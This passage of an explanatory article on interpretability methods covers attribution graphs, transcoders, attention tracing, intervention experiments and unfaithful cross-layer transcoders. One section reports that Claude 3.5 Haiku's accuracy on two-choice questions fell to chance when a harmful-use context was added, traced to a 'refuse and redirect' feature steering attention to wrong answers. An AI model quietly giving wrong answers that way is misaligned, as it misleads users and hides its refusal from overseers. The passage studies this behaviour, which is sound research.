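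However, the score of 0.70 is for the 55-node graph, not the drawing a researcher makes from it. Such drawings contain far fewer nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour the drawings account for.

Researchers can also get a small graph by training the transcoder to use very few features, but this loses more than pruning does. Lindsey and colleagues recommend using a transcoder with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning.

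### Why attention moved the information

Transcoders approximate only the MLP layers, so the resulting circuit may cover only part of the mechanism, as Barez and colleagues point out. The attention patterns are also frozen, so the graph leaves out the reasons for them.

A trace can show which word a model copied without showing why it copied that word, and for some prompts that reason is the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text about visiting Aunt Sally that breaks off just after a second "Aunt", and the model added "Sally". In the graph, features for the earlier "Sally" lead directly to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the output. The graph is correct, but it doesn't show why the model copied "Sally" and not "visiting". Interpretability researchers had already explained this behaviour in much smaller models. Those models have induction heads,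 which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could count as a step backwards here.

The researchers had the same trouble with a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The model chose B from the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. According to the graph, it chose B because of a feature that is active on the text after "(B)". The graph does not show how the model knew that 1945 was right. The researchers searched manually and found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these were crucial. They write that leaving out attention makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

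### Tracing attention through pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a repair at Anthropic. How strongly a head attends from one position to another depends on a score, which the head computes from the residual streams at both positions:

$$s = x_q^{\top}\,W_{QK}\,x_k$$

Here $x_q$ is the stream at the position that receives the information (the query side), $x_k$ is the stream at the position it may come from (the key side), and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix that belongs to the head. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can rewrite each stream as a sum of feature directions $v$, multiplied by their activations, plus a constant bias and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives

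$$s = \sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\left(v_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,v_j\right) + \text{terms that involve a bias or an error}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations on the query and key sides. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. If 100 features are active on each side, there are 10,000 pairs, so researchers list them by size and read the largest.

They also need to know which heads to examine. For every edge in the graph, Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each head contributed. This is impractical with transcoders, because two features may be many layers apart, and the number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with that distance. They instead use SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so each edge crosses only one layer. But edges that pass through an MLP are then no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied, which is the weakness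 transcoders were meant to remove.

The method explained most of the "Aunt Sally" example. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to "Aunt" because a feature for first names pairs with a feature for titles that precede a name. These heads copy the information that Sally is an aunt. Later, at the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because they match names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular.

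To test this, the researchers suppressed the features for names of aunts and uncles on "Sally", but only where the relevant heads use them to compute attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensate when some stop attending. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to get the same effect.

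For the multiple-choice question, researchers found attention heads that tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Changing the "correct answer" features on the options changed the model's choice. The trace goes back one more step, to features for 1945 as the end of the war and for the question itself. Beyond that, error nodes hide the inputs from other positions, so the repaired trace still doesn't fully explain how the model arrived at the date.

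A third case shows that the missing information can reverse the answer. The model says yes when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and no when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features that lead to the answer receive strong input from rather similar features on "banana". The clear difference is which attention heads carry that input. One group attends when the colour in the question matches the banana's, and another when it doesn't. On the "yellow" question, suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer to no. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

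Even with these additions, a trace explains a head's attention scores better than it explains the resulting attention weights. The weights add up to 1, so each one depends on the scores at every position. With two positions, a score of 3 gets 95% of the attention if the other score is 0, but only 5% if the other score is 6. To explain why a head attended to one word, a researcher may therefore have to explain why it didn't attend to the others, and Kamath and colleagues have to look for the effects of competing scores by hand.

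### Multiple-choice questions with a harmful purpose

*Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, applies the method to a more worrying behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-choice questions, all correctly. When the researchers put a sentence before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. This is about what guessing would give, so the model was not picking the wrong answer every time.

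In about 93% of cases, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one, so the harmful context had usually not changed what the model treated as true. The heads that normally attend to the correct answer often attended to the wrong one, so the errors were not explained by a later layer switching the answer after attention had selected the right one.

The researchers traced the change to a feature they call "refuse and redirect", which is usually active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. This feature, on the query side of the answer-selecting heads, pairs with harm-detection features on the key side to lower the attention score. The pair's effect on the score was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The researchers found almost no interaction between "refuse and redirect" and the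 "correct answer" features.

Steering the "refuse and redirect" feature negatively restored accuracy to 93%. Steering it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, which is good evidence that the feature acts through attention. A graph with frozen attention patterns would have shown that a wrong letter moved to the output, but not why.

The account of harm detection is weaker. If the harm feature on the correct option lowers attention to it, suppressing that feature should restore the correct answer, but it did not do so consistently. Adding the harm feature to the wrong option restored accuracy to only 81% and required steering at more layers, including earlier ones. The researchers suggest that harm detection may be spread over many features. They also found that the part of the stream their features fail to reconstruct interacts with "refuse and redirect" in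 ways they don't yet understand.

### Replacing attention with sparse units

Tracing pairs of features leaves the original attention heads in place. But a head may do several unrelated jobs, and one job may be spread over several heads. Some researchers have therefore tried to replace attention with sparse units, just as transcoders replace MLPs. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported early work on this at Anthropic in *Progress on Attention*. Kamath and colleagues later tried one such replacement, the multi-token transcoder, but its errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs, so they chose SAEs on the residual stream instead.

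In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced attention layers with thousands of small heads. Only a few are active at a time, and each writes along a single direction. In February 2026, the same team combined these heads with transcoders in what it calls Complete Replacement Models, according to the release notes of OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*. Two months later, in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced a public tool that makes trace graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model. Each attention unit in these graphs has its own node, with a list of the feature pairs that made it attend where it did.

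Such graphs can explain attention that the original graphs took as given. But the new units are imitations too, so the graphs may now misrepresent attention as well as the MLPs.

Another option is to train the model further so that its attention becomes sparse, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes. To account for 90% of the attribution, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2, and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads were involved instead of more than forty. The explanation is much simpler, but it describes the retrained model, and the original may have reached its answer differently.

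### Features that stayed off

An answer can also depend on a feature that was not active. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person. The model has "can't answer" features, which are suppressed by features for familiar people. When someone asks about Michael Jordan, the model answers partly because its "can't answer" features are inactive.

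Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives 2.0 from features for the question and −3.0 from features for Michael Jordan. The total is −1.0, which is below the feature's threshold, so its activation is zero. The graph includes only active features, so it leaves out both the "can't answer" feature and the −3.0 edge that would lead to it. If the question were about an unknown person, the −3.0 would disappear, the feature would be active at 2.0, and the model might decline to answer.

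Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect that it matters. To find candidates, Ameisen and colleagues compare pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about the invented "Michael Batkin", and look at features active in at least one. This worked for the "can't answer" features, but someone had to think of the right comparison first. Attribution graphs are attractive partly because researchers can explore them without a hypothesis, and relying on paired prompts loses some of that advantage.

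Searching for suppressed features without a hypothesis is hard because nearly all of the 30 million features in the Haiku dictionary are inactive on any one token. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for features that would become active if one other feature were ablated. In the joint report, Lindsey and colleagues still list the search for important suppressive edges as an open problem.

A trace can also miss backup heads, like the ones that took over in GPT-2 when researchers ablated the name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) presents a way to find them by removing the main heads and seeing which others become important. It measures the gap between how the circuit and the full model respond to the same ablation. The gap was 0.47 for the main circuit alone and 0.30 for the circuit documented in earlier work. Adding eight heads found by the new method substantially completed the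 circuit. A trace of the original answer can leave out backup heads and still be right about that answer, since they did little to produce it. It misleads only if someone uses it to predict what the model would do without the main heads.

### Partial traces and false ones

A trace that leaves something out is partial, but it is false only if it contains errors. The original "Aunt Sally" graph correctly shows that the model copied "Sally" from the earlier sentence, but it doesn't show why. Someone might fill that gap with a false assumption that isn't in the graph, such as that the model repeats the last name it has seen. If the text went on to mention a friend called Tom, that reader would expect "Tom", whereas the feature pairs that Kamath and colleagues found favour "Sally".

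An omission can also make the trace's predictions wrong. An error node is a constant in the graph, but the part of the computation it stands for may depend on earlier features. In the small example, the target feature received 1.0 from the source feature, 0.6 from a token and −0.2 from an error node. Suppose these numbers are right, but in the original model the −0.2 also comes from the source feature, by a route the transcoder missed. If a researcher sets the source feature to zero, the trace still includes the −0.2 and predicts 0.4, while the original model gives 0.6.

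The replacement and graph completeness scores can't detect false edges. They measure how much influence comes from error nodes, and they are calculated as if every other edge were correct. A trace that attributes influence to the wrong token gets the same scores as one that attributes it to the right token if their edge weights are the same.

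## What do intervention experiments show?

To find a false edge, researchers have to change something inside the original model and see whether the model responds as the trace predicts. In the small example, setting the source feature to zero was enough to show that the trace was wrong.

In their joint report, Lindsey and colleagues treat attribution graphs as hypotheses about circuits, to check and refine with intervention experiments. A hypothesis gains more support from passing a harder test, and some of the published tests were easy to pass.

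### How to change a feature the model doesn't have

Features belong to the transcoder, so nobody can switch one off in the original model directly. Researchers can only change the output of the MLP layers by the amount that the feature is supposed to contribute. If $y^\ell$ is the MLP's normal output at layer $\ell$, $a_s$ the feature's activation and $W_{dec,s}^{\ell}$ its decoder vector for that layer, the changed output is

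$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M-1)\,a_s\,W_{dec,s}^{\ell}$$

The number $M$ is the steering factor. A factor of 1 changes nothing and a factor of 0 ablates the feature. A factor of −1 reverses it, which is twice as large a change as ablation.

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) writes to many layers, so changing its output at each layer as the model runs can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the output of layer 2 and 1 to the output of layer 3, but the second 1 appears only because the MLP at layer 3 reads what layer 2 wrote. Removing the feature should lower the residual stream by 2. But if a researcher subtracts 1 at layer 2 and lets the model run on, the MLP at layer 3 receives a smaller input and lowers its own output by 1. Subtracting the feature's contribution at layer 3 then removes another 1, so the stream falls by 3. The error can grow considerably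 over many layers.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call constrained patching. They run the model on the unchanged prompt and store the output of every MLP layer. Then they choose a range of layers, apply the change to the stored outputs in that range, and hold the MLP outputs there at the resulting values, whatever the input. In the example, the change at layer 2 no longer affects layer 3's output, so the stream falls by 2, as it should. After that range, the model's own MLPs run normally, and the researchers record the effects on later features and the output. Attention patterns stay fixed at their values from the unchanged run.

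Choosing where to end the range is difficult because ending it early leaves out whatever the feature writes to later layers, and ending it late holds fixed the layers whose response the researchers want to observe. In the "DAG" example, the "Analytics" features work mostly through features in layer 13 and above, so their effect on the output should level off before the range reaches layer 13 and shrink as the range includes more of those layers.

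Iterative patching instead allows reactions inside the range. After the first change, the transcoder recomputes the features layer by layer to the end of the range, and these features may take new values or become active for the first time. The researchers then put the resulting stream back into the original model. This captures more of the feature's total effect, but the transcoder computes the reactions, so inside the range the experiment shows how the imitation behaves rather than the original model. Errors also build up as the method repeatedly converts the stream into features and back. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking the edges of a graph.

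### 36 + 59

Interventions in the case studies mostly had the effects expected from the graphs. On the "DAG" prompt, reversing the features for one word weakened the features for its initial, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the "say DA_" features. On "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one path from "sport" to sports in general and another from "Michael Jordan" to basketball. Suppressing the features on either path had a large effect on the answer and a smaller effect on the features of the other path, as expected if the paths are parallel. The same team also used interventions to test accounts of planning and two-step recall.

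Their most detailed case is the sum "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph splits the problem into the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. In the ones-digit pathway, features for numbers that end in 6 and in 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that pair of endings, "_6 + _9", which activates features for sums that end in 5. In the magnitude pathway, features for numbers near 30 and near 59 lead to a feature for sums around 92. Only one number within five of 92 ends in 5, so the two pathways are enough to pick out 95. They come together in features for sums that end in 95. (The researchers at first mislabelled some of the addition features.)

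There is an argument for the lookup step that doesn't depend on any intervention. A feature adds up its inputs and is active if the total passes a threshold. Write $f(x+y)$ for the total when the prompt asks for $x+y$. If each number contributes separately, then

$$f(1+4) + f(2+3) = f(1+3) + f(2+4)$$

Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" adds one contribution from each number and activates when the total is above a threshold. It has to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both of those totals must be above the threshold. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 are made up of the same four contributions, so at least one of them must be above it too, and the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. A feature therefore can't detect the sum from the separate numbers in one step, and something like a lookup table has to come in between.

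Ameisen and colleagues then reversed one supernode at a time. Reversing the "_6" features weakened the whole ones-digit pathway but left the magnitude pathway mostly intact. Reversing the features for the approximate size of either number weakened the magnitude pathway but not the ones-digit pathway. This is good evidence that the pathways are separate, because general damage to the model would have weakened both each time. Reversing the "_6 + _9" feature spread the model's answers over a range of about five, as expected if the model still had the size of the sum but had lost its last digit.

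The answers are harder to interpret. With the "_6" features reversed, the model confidently gave 98. The tens digit was still right, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the 9 had replaced the missing 6. By the same reasoning, reversing the "_9" features should leave 6 + 6 and give 92, but the model gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn readers to be skeptical of "such numerology".

Both times, the graph correctly predicted that the last digit would be wrong and the answer would stay about the same size. It doesn't explain why the digit became 8 or 1. The label "around 92" also doesn't explain why the model output 98, since 88 also ends in 8 and is closer to 92. The experiment therefore supports the division into two pathways much better than it supports any account of how the ones-digit pathway behaves after it is disturbed.

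### Tests of whole graphs

Case studies cover mechanisms that the researchers found interesting, and those may be the ones the method handles best. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also ran three broader tests.

| What they changed | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ablated every feature, one at a time | Its influence on the output in the graph, and how far the model's output probabilities moved | Influence predicted the effect better than direct edges or activation did |
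| Ablated every feature, one at a time | Its influence on each later feature, and how much that feature changed | Spearman correlation of 0.72 |
| Made the same change in the local replacement model and the original | The resulting changes in the two models' internal states | After one layer, a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4 |

The first two tests used 20 prompts. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A value of 0.72 means that pairs with a strong influence in the graph tended to have a large effect in the model. Ameisen and colleagues also found few pairs with a strong influence and no effect, or the reverse.

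But a graph can rank the effects correctly and still get their sizes wrong. The influence measure also ignores direction, so the researchers took the absolute value of each effect. A graph could therefore do well on this test even if many of its edges had the wrong sign.

The third test is more demanding. If $d$ is the change in the original model's state at some layer and $\hat{d}$ the change in the local replacement model's, the two measures are

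$$\text{cosine similarity} = \frac{d\cdot\hat{d}}{\|d\|\,\|\hat{d}\|}, \qquad \text{normalised squared error} = \frac{\|d-\hat{d}\|^2}{\|d\|^2}$$

The cosine depends only on direction. It is 1 if both changes point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. The error also depends on size, and a replacement model that showed no change would have an error of 1. If $\hat{d}$ has the right length and a cosine of 0.8, the error is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. The two reported figures are therefore consistent with a change of about the right size in a somewhat wrong direction.

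The discrepancies compound over later layers. Errors in direction grow gradually, while errors in size can become large. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen divisors cause the errors in size, because the original model's divisors change when the stream does.

Larger dictionaries reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately, but in this test the directions of their responses were slightly less faithful and the sizes had more severe errors. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) responded in similar directions to CLTs and had a smaller error after one layer, but errors accumulated slightly faster in the largest PLTs. A low reconstruction error is therefore not a good guide to how a transcoder will respond to a change.

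These results look inconsistent with the successful case studies, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. Part of the explanation may be that the case studies use tests that are easier to pass. They mostly check whether a group of features goes up or down, whereas the third test compares the whole internal state in both direction and size.

### Results that were bound to agree

Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites feature B, B excites feature C, and C makes the token X more likely. If a researcher suppresses A and B weakens, this does little to confirm the edge from A to B, because B was almost certain to weaken.

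The experiment changes the residual stream along feature A's decoder vectors and measures feature B with B's encoder vector. The edge between them in the graph is computed from the same vectors, so if the intervention range ends at B's layer, the result has to agree with the edge, even for a transcoder with random weights.

Ameisen and colleagues say that the effect on B comes "for free", and that the real test is whether C and the output then change as predicted. To reach C through B, the change has to pass through the original model's own MLPs, which the transcoder may have approximated poorly. In the addition example, the "_6 + _9" feature is almost guaranteed to respond to a change in the "_6" features, so the responses of the "_95" features and of the answer are better evidence.

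The correlation of 0.72 has the same problem. It probably overstates how well graphs predict knock-on effects, because some of the feature pairs in that test are connected by direct edges, where agreement is nearly automatic.

### How hard the features had to be pushed

Removing a feature that contributes to an answer should weaken that answer. But Ameisen and colleagues often had to go beyond removing features and set them to negative multiples of their original values before the model's prediction changed meaningfully. When they added a feature that was not active on a prompt, they often used activations far higher than the feature normally reaches.

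In the "DAG" example, reversing the "say _A" supernode with a factor of −1 had only a minor effect on the output, while a factor of −5 had a visible one. The paper attributes the weak effect partly to the supernode containing only one feature and acting on the output indirectly, through "say DA_". More generally, it suggests that its experiments may capture real mechanisms incompletely, because a feature is often only one of several that do the same job, and constrained patching misses whatever the feature writes after the last layer of the patched range. Using a larger factor compensates for the missing part.

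This is reasonable, but it weakens the test. A transcoder feature is never negative on any text, so a negative factor always gives it a value that no text could produce. A researcher who raises the factor until the output changes also won't find out whether the trace understates or overstates the feature's role.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measured how much the size of a change matters. They gave pairs of statements, one true and one false, to four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and asked for a verdict. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then changed these core neurons by degrees, on a scale where +1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on the other statement of the pair, and 0 is halfway between.

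Between +1 and −1, the contributions of many later units changed linearly. Beyond −1, the response levelled off. Some units' contributions also changed sign. In Gemma 2 9B, one later neuron's contribution went from −2.1 (against the right verdict) to +3.9 (in favour of it) as the researchers pushed the core neurons further.

Steering factors move a feature far along this scale. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on the prompt and 0 on a comparison prompt. Ablation sets it to 0, which is −1 on the scale. A factor of −1 sets it to −2, which is −3 on the scale, and a factor of −5 sets it to −10, which is −11. Ahmad and colleagues studied neurons and other directions in the weights, not transcoder features, so their limits may not carry over exactly. But they give reason to doubt that a factor of −5 shows what the feature does at its normal strength.

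At high steering strengths, an output can change a great deal without showing much about the original answer. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a project that used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to make a model talk about the Eiffel Tower, found that only a narrow range of strengths worked well, around half the typical size of the layer's activations. Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* gives an example of steering beyond such a range. The model used both "he" and "she" in its answer without steering, but turned to gender in nursing at a factor of 5 and gender in education at a factor of 12.

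### The best layer, whole groups and frozen attention

The choice of layers also makes an experiment more likely to agree with the graph. In the case studies, the researchers usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. Trying several is reasonable because nobody knows in advance where the range should end. But the largest of several measurements tends to overstate the effect, and a graph that is right about a feature should predict its effect for every range.

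They also changed whole supernodes at once, so a supernode of six features could pass the test even if only two of them had any effect. Ameisen and colleagues call their validation "very coarse" for these reasons, and note that the graphs imply much finer predictions than such experiments can test. Ideally, one should be able to predict how changing any feature at any layer would affect any other feature.

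The third choice is to freeze the attention patterns, as the trace does. This makes the comparison with the graph fair, but both the test and the trace then miss any effect a feature has by changing those patterns. Such effects can be large. In the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the model chose C when Ameisen and colleagues activated the "correct answer" features on option C. When they froze attention, the same intervention did not change the answer. Someone who ran only the standard test, with attention frozen, would have concluded that these features don't matter.

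### When the rest of the model compensates

Self-repair can make a correct trace fail, whereas the problems so far make it too easy for a trace to pass. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers knocked out an attention layer in a model that was recalling a fact, another attention layer compensated by increasing its effect. The backup heads in GPT-2 had done something similar. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends the finding to individual heads in several models and to the whole range of text the models learned from, though the compensation was imperfect and noisy. Ameisen and colleagues mention the same risk for features, since inactive ones could switch on and dampen the intervention's effect.

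It isn't obvious why a model should have this ability. *The Hydra Effect* points out that models don't undergo such ablations in normal use, so keeping backup components for them seems to waste parameters. Ahmad and colleagues argue that no backups are needed, because the components that seem to step in were already active in the intact model, working against the main signal. They call these components counterweights. In their account, when the main signal weakens, the counterweights weaken too, so the answer partly survives.

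For example, suppose a core neuron adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and a counterweight, whose output is always −0.4 times the core's, subtracts 2, for a total of 3. If a researcher removes the core's 5, the counterweight's −2 disappears as well, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. The difference comes from the counterweight's fixed relation to the core, although it looks as if something has repaired part of the damage.

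To test this, Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 units downstream of the core neurons, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words for true and false. The responses of 68 units followed a straight line with a reliable slope. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the core. Lines fitted to three strengths also predicted the responses at strengths in between, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. A component that stayed inactive and then switched on at some point would have produced a bend. In the GPT-2 circuit for the Mary and John sentences, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach followed a line, and all seven were counterweights. The other three did not follow a line and may work by a different mechanism.

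A counterweight is active in the intact model, so it can appear in an attribution graph with a negative effect on the answer, and a careful reader could predict the apparent repair from the graph. But a feature that switches on only after the ablation is missing from the graph. If Ahmad and colleagues are right about most cases, self-repair is a smaller problem for traces than it seemed, as long as researchers keep track of negative effects and don't prune the counterweights.

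### Directions that work but that the model doesn't use

An intervention can also change the answer exactly as predicted, but through a pathway that the model never uses without the intervention. This can happen with activation patching, in which researchers copy part of a model's internal state from a run on one input into a run on another.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for* (2023) explains the problem with a network of three hidden units. With simple weights, such a network could be

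$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output $y$ always equals the input $x$, and only $h_3$ passes the value from input to output. The unit $h_1$ follows the input but is not connected to the output, and $h_2$ is connected to the output but is zero on every input.

On an input of 1, the units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. On an input of 3, they are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in only the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally, using its value from the run on 3. The two runs differ by (2, 0) in $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the component of this difference along the patched direction is (1, 1). The units become (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

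The patch switched on a unit that is normally off, using a difference in a unit that has no influence. Patching $h_3$ would have had the same effect, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that the network carries its answer along this direction.

One way to detect this is to patch only the part of the direction that is connected to the output. Here that part is $h_2$, which doesn't differ between the runs, so the effect disappears. Another way is to check how much the connected part varies over normal inputs, and in this network it doesn't vary at all.

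Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It*, propose a more general comparison, in which one patches the whole state at the same place. In the toy network, copying both $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives (3, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1, so patching the chosen direction alone has a larger effect than patching the whole state. They prove that when a state is split into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of the parts add up to approximately the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. Here the chosen direction raises the output by 2 and the direction at right angles to it lowers it by 2, for a total of 0.

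In real models, patching a single direction can also change the answer more than patching the whole state. One published direction for sentiment scored 109.8% on a measure where patching the whole state scores exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction in a small Qwen model to change its verdict on film reviews from "great" to "terrible". Patching that direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review. When they changed only the training objective, so that it aimed for the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. The larger effect came from how they trained the direction and was not evidence that it was closer to the model's own mechanism.

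Researchers disagree about how common the dormant route is. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that Wu and colleagues reject this interpretation of one well-known case, while Grant and colleagues (2026) show that interventions can push a model into states it doesn't normally enter and activate hidden pathways.

Transcoder features should be less prone to the problem. Training rewards them for accurately reconstructing MLP outputs, not for having a large effect on the answer, so they are unlikely to point along a dormant direction. But the researchers reintroduce some selection for large effects when they choose the layers with the largest effect and raise the steering factor until the answer changes. The comparison with the whole state would be a useful check here too. If changing one supernode moves the answer further than replacing the entire MLP output over the same layers, the larger effect needs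 an explanation.

### What a demanding test would look like

For the sum 36 + 59, replacing the "_6" features would be a much sharper test than reversing them. The researchers could swap in the features that are active on a number ending in 4, at the strength they have in a prompt like "34+59=". If the ones-digit pathway works as the graph shows, the model should then answer 93. This swap keeps each feature within its normal range, and the model would be unlikely to answer 93 by luck if the account of the pathway were wrong.

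The next step would be to repeat the replacement while holding the "_6 + _9" lookup feature, and any lookup feature for 4 and 9, at their original values. If the effect passes through these features, the answer should return to 95. If it stays at 93, the model has another route from the digits to the answer, and the graph either omits that route or puts the lookup step in the wrong place. Without this check, an experiment can show that the first and last steps of a chain are connected without showing whether the effect passes through the steps between them.

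The researchers would need to write down the expected size and direction of each effect beforehand, report results for every range of layers, and repeat the experiment with attention free to change. They would also need to change features of similar strength that the graph treats as irrelevant. If those changes move the answer just as much, the original result is little evidence that the graph picked out the right features.

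Gao and colleagues came closer to this standard with their sparse models than anyone has with attribution graphs. One of their circuits, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, selects a single or double quotation mark to close a Python string. It does this almost perfectly with every other node fixed at its average. They also showed that, across their circuits, deleting the few nodes involved severely harmed performance, and they checked their descriptions of individual nodes by patching. Each circuit they interpreted took about a day of a researcher's time, even though the tasks were simple and the models were built to be easy to read. Doing the same for graphs of a commercial model would require automating the experiments, which Lindsey and colleagues list as an open question.

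## Can a trace predict the answer but misdescribe the steps?

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on a tiny network. They had set the network's weights by hand, so they knew its steps. The CLT reproduced every layer's output perfectly but got the steps wrong.

### A network with two known steps

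The network has four inputs, each either 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the answer is true only if a differs from b and c differs from d. There are two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer has one:

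$$i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

Take the input a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1. Then e = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and f = ReLU(−3) = 0. In the same way, g = 1 and h = 0. The second layer gives i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1, which means true. If d changes to 1, then g and h are both 0, and i = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. The second layer's only inputs are the first layer's outputs.

Lange and colleagues trained the CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with up to 32 features per layer. With enough pressure towards sparsity, no second-layer feature was ever active. The CLT relied entirely on eight first-layer features, which acted as a lookup table. Four of them represent the four input combinations that make the answer true, and they write the correct values for both layers at once. The other four each detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the values that should then be zero.

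A trace built on this CLT therefore goes from the inputs to a feature for "this combination", then straight to i. It omits the real network's only path to i, which runs from e and g. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) trained on the same network also reconstructed it perfectly, but their second-layer features take input only from e, f, g and h, as they should.

If someone erases e and g between the two layers, the real network computes ReLU(0 − 1) = 0, but the CLT trace predicts that i stays at 1.

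A researcher could easily miss this with an ordinary ablation. If they remove the lookup feature's contributions to both layers, i falls to 0. If they remove only its contribution to the first layer, e and g disappear and the second layer computes 0 by itself. The output is 0 both times, which seems to confirm that the feature causes it. The researcher would notice a problem only after working out that, according to the trace, the second experiment should have left i unchanged.

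### Why training rewards the shortcut

The CLT's sparsity penalty adds tanh(c × decoder length × activation) for each active feature, where decoder length is the length of the feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one. Suppose c times the activation is 1 and every decoder vector has length 1.

| Arrangement | Decoder length | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four features, each writing to one layer | 1 each | 4 × tanh(1) ≈ 3.05 |
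| One feature writing to four layers | √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 | tanh(2) ≈ 0.96 |

The single feature gets a smaller penalty because its decoder length grows only with the square root of the number of layers and because tanh levels off. Even writing to eight layers would give a penalty of only 0.99. Some CLTs have no such penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the most active features, and extra decoder vectors don't count toward that number.

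The penalty applies only to features that are active on the current input, so a lookup table isn't penalized for needing more features in total than a step-by-step calculation. On the input above, a faithful account needs three active features, for e, g and i, with a total penalty of 3 × tanh(1) ≈ 2.28. One lookup feature can write the same three values while the rest of the table stays inactive. Its decoder has length √3, so the penalty is only tanh(√3) ≈ 0.94. Both solutions reconstruct perfectly, so the reconstruction term doesn't offset this difference.

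The table must fit in the dictionary, though. Four inputs have 16 combinations, but 20 inputs have more than a million. Lange and colleagues accept that such tables may be impossible in realistic settings, which would make a CLT more likely to follow the real intermediate steps.

### Early layers in real models

If CLTs take this shortcut in language models, a disproportionate share of their active features should be in early layers. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of 12 to 15 active. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the PLTs, the number of active features was similar across layers, even though the researchers had trained all the layers together with the same kind of summed loss.

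They also traced memorised passages, handwritten prompts and sentences from the web in Gemma 2 2B, using transcoders that other groups had trained. (Their write-up gives the number of prompts as both 60 and 45.) With PLTs, the total contribution to the top output grew roughly evenly with depth, whereas with the CLT nearly all of it came from features in the first two layers.

Both results fit the theory, but they would also fit a CLT working as intended. CLTs are supposed to move work into early layers when the later layers only repeat it. A feature that really persists through ten layers looks the same in the dictionary as one that skips nine layers of computation.

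### Repeated steps and skipped steps

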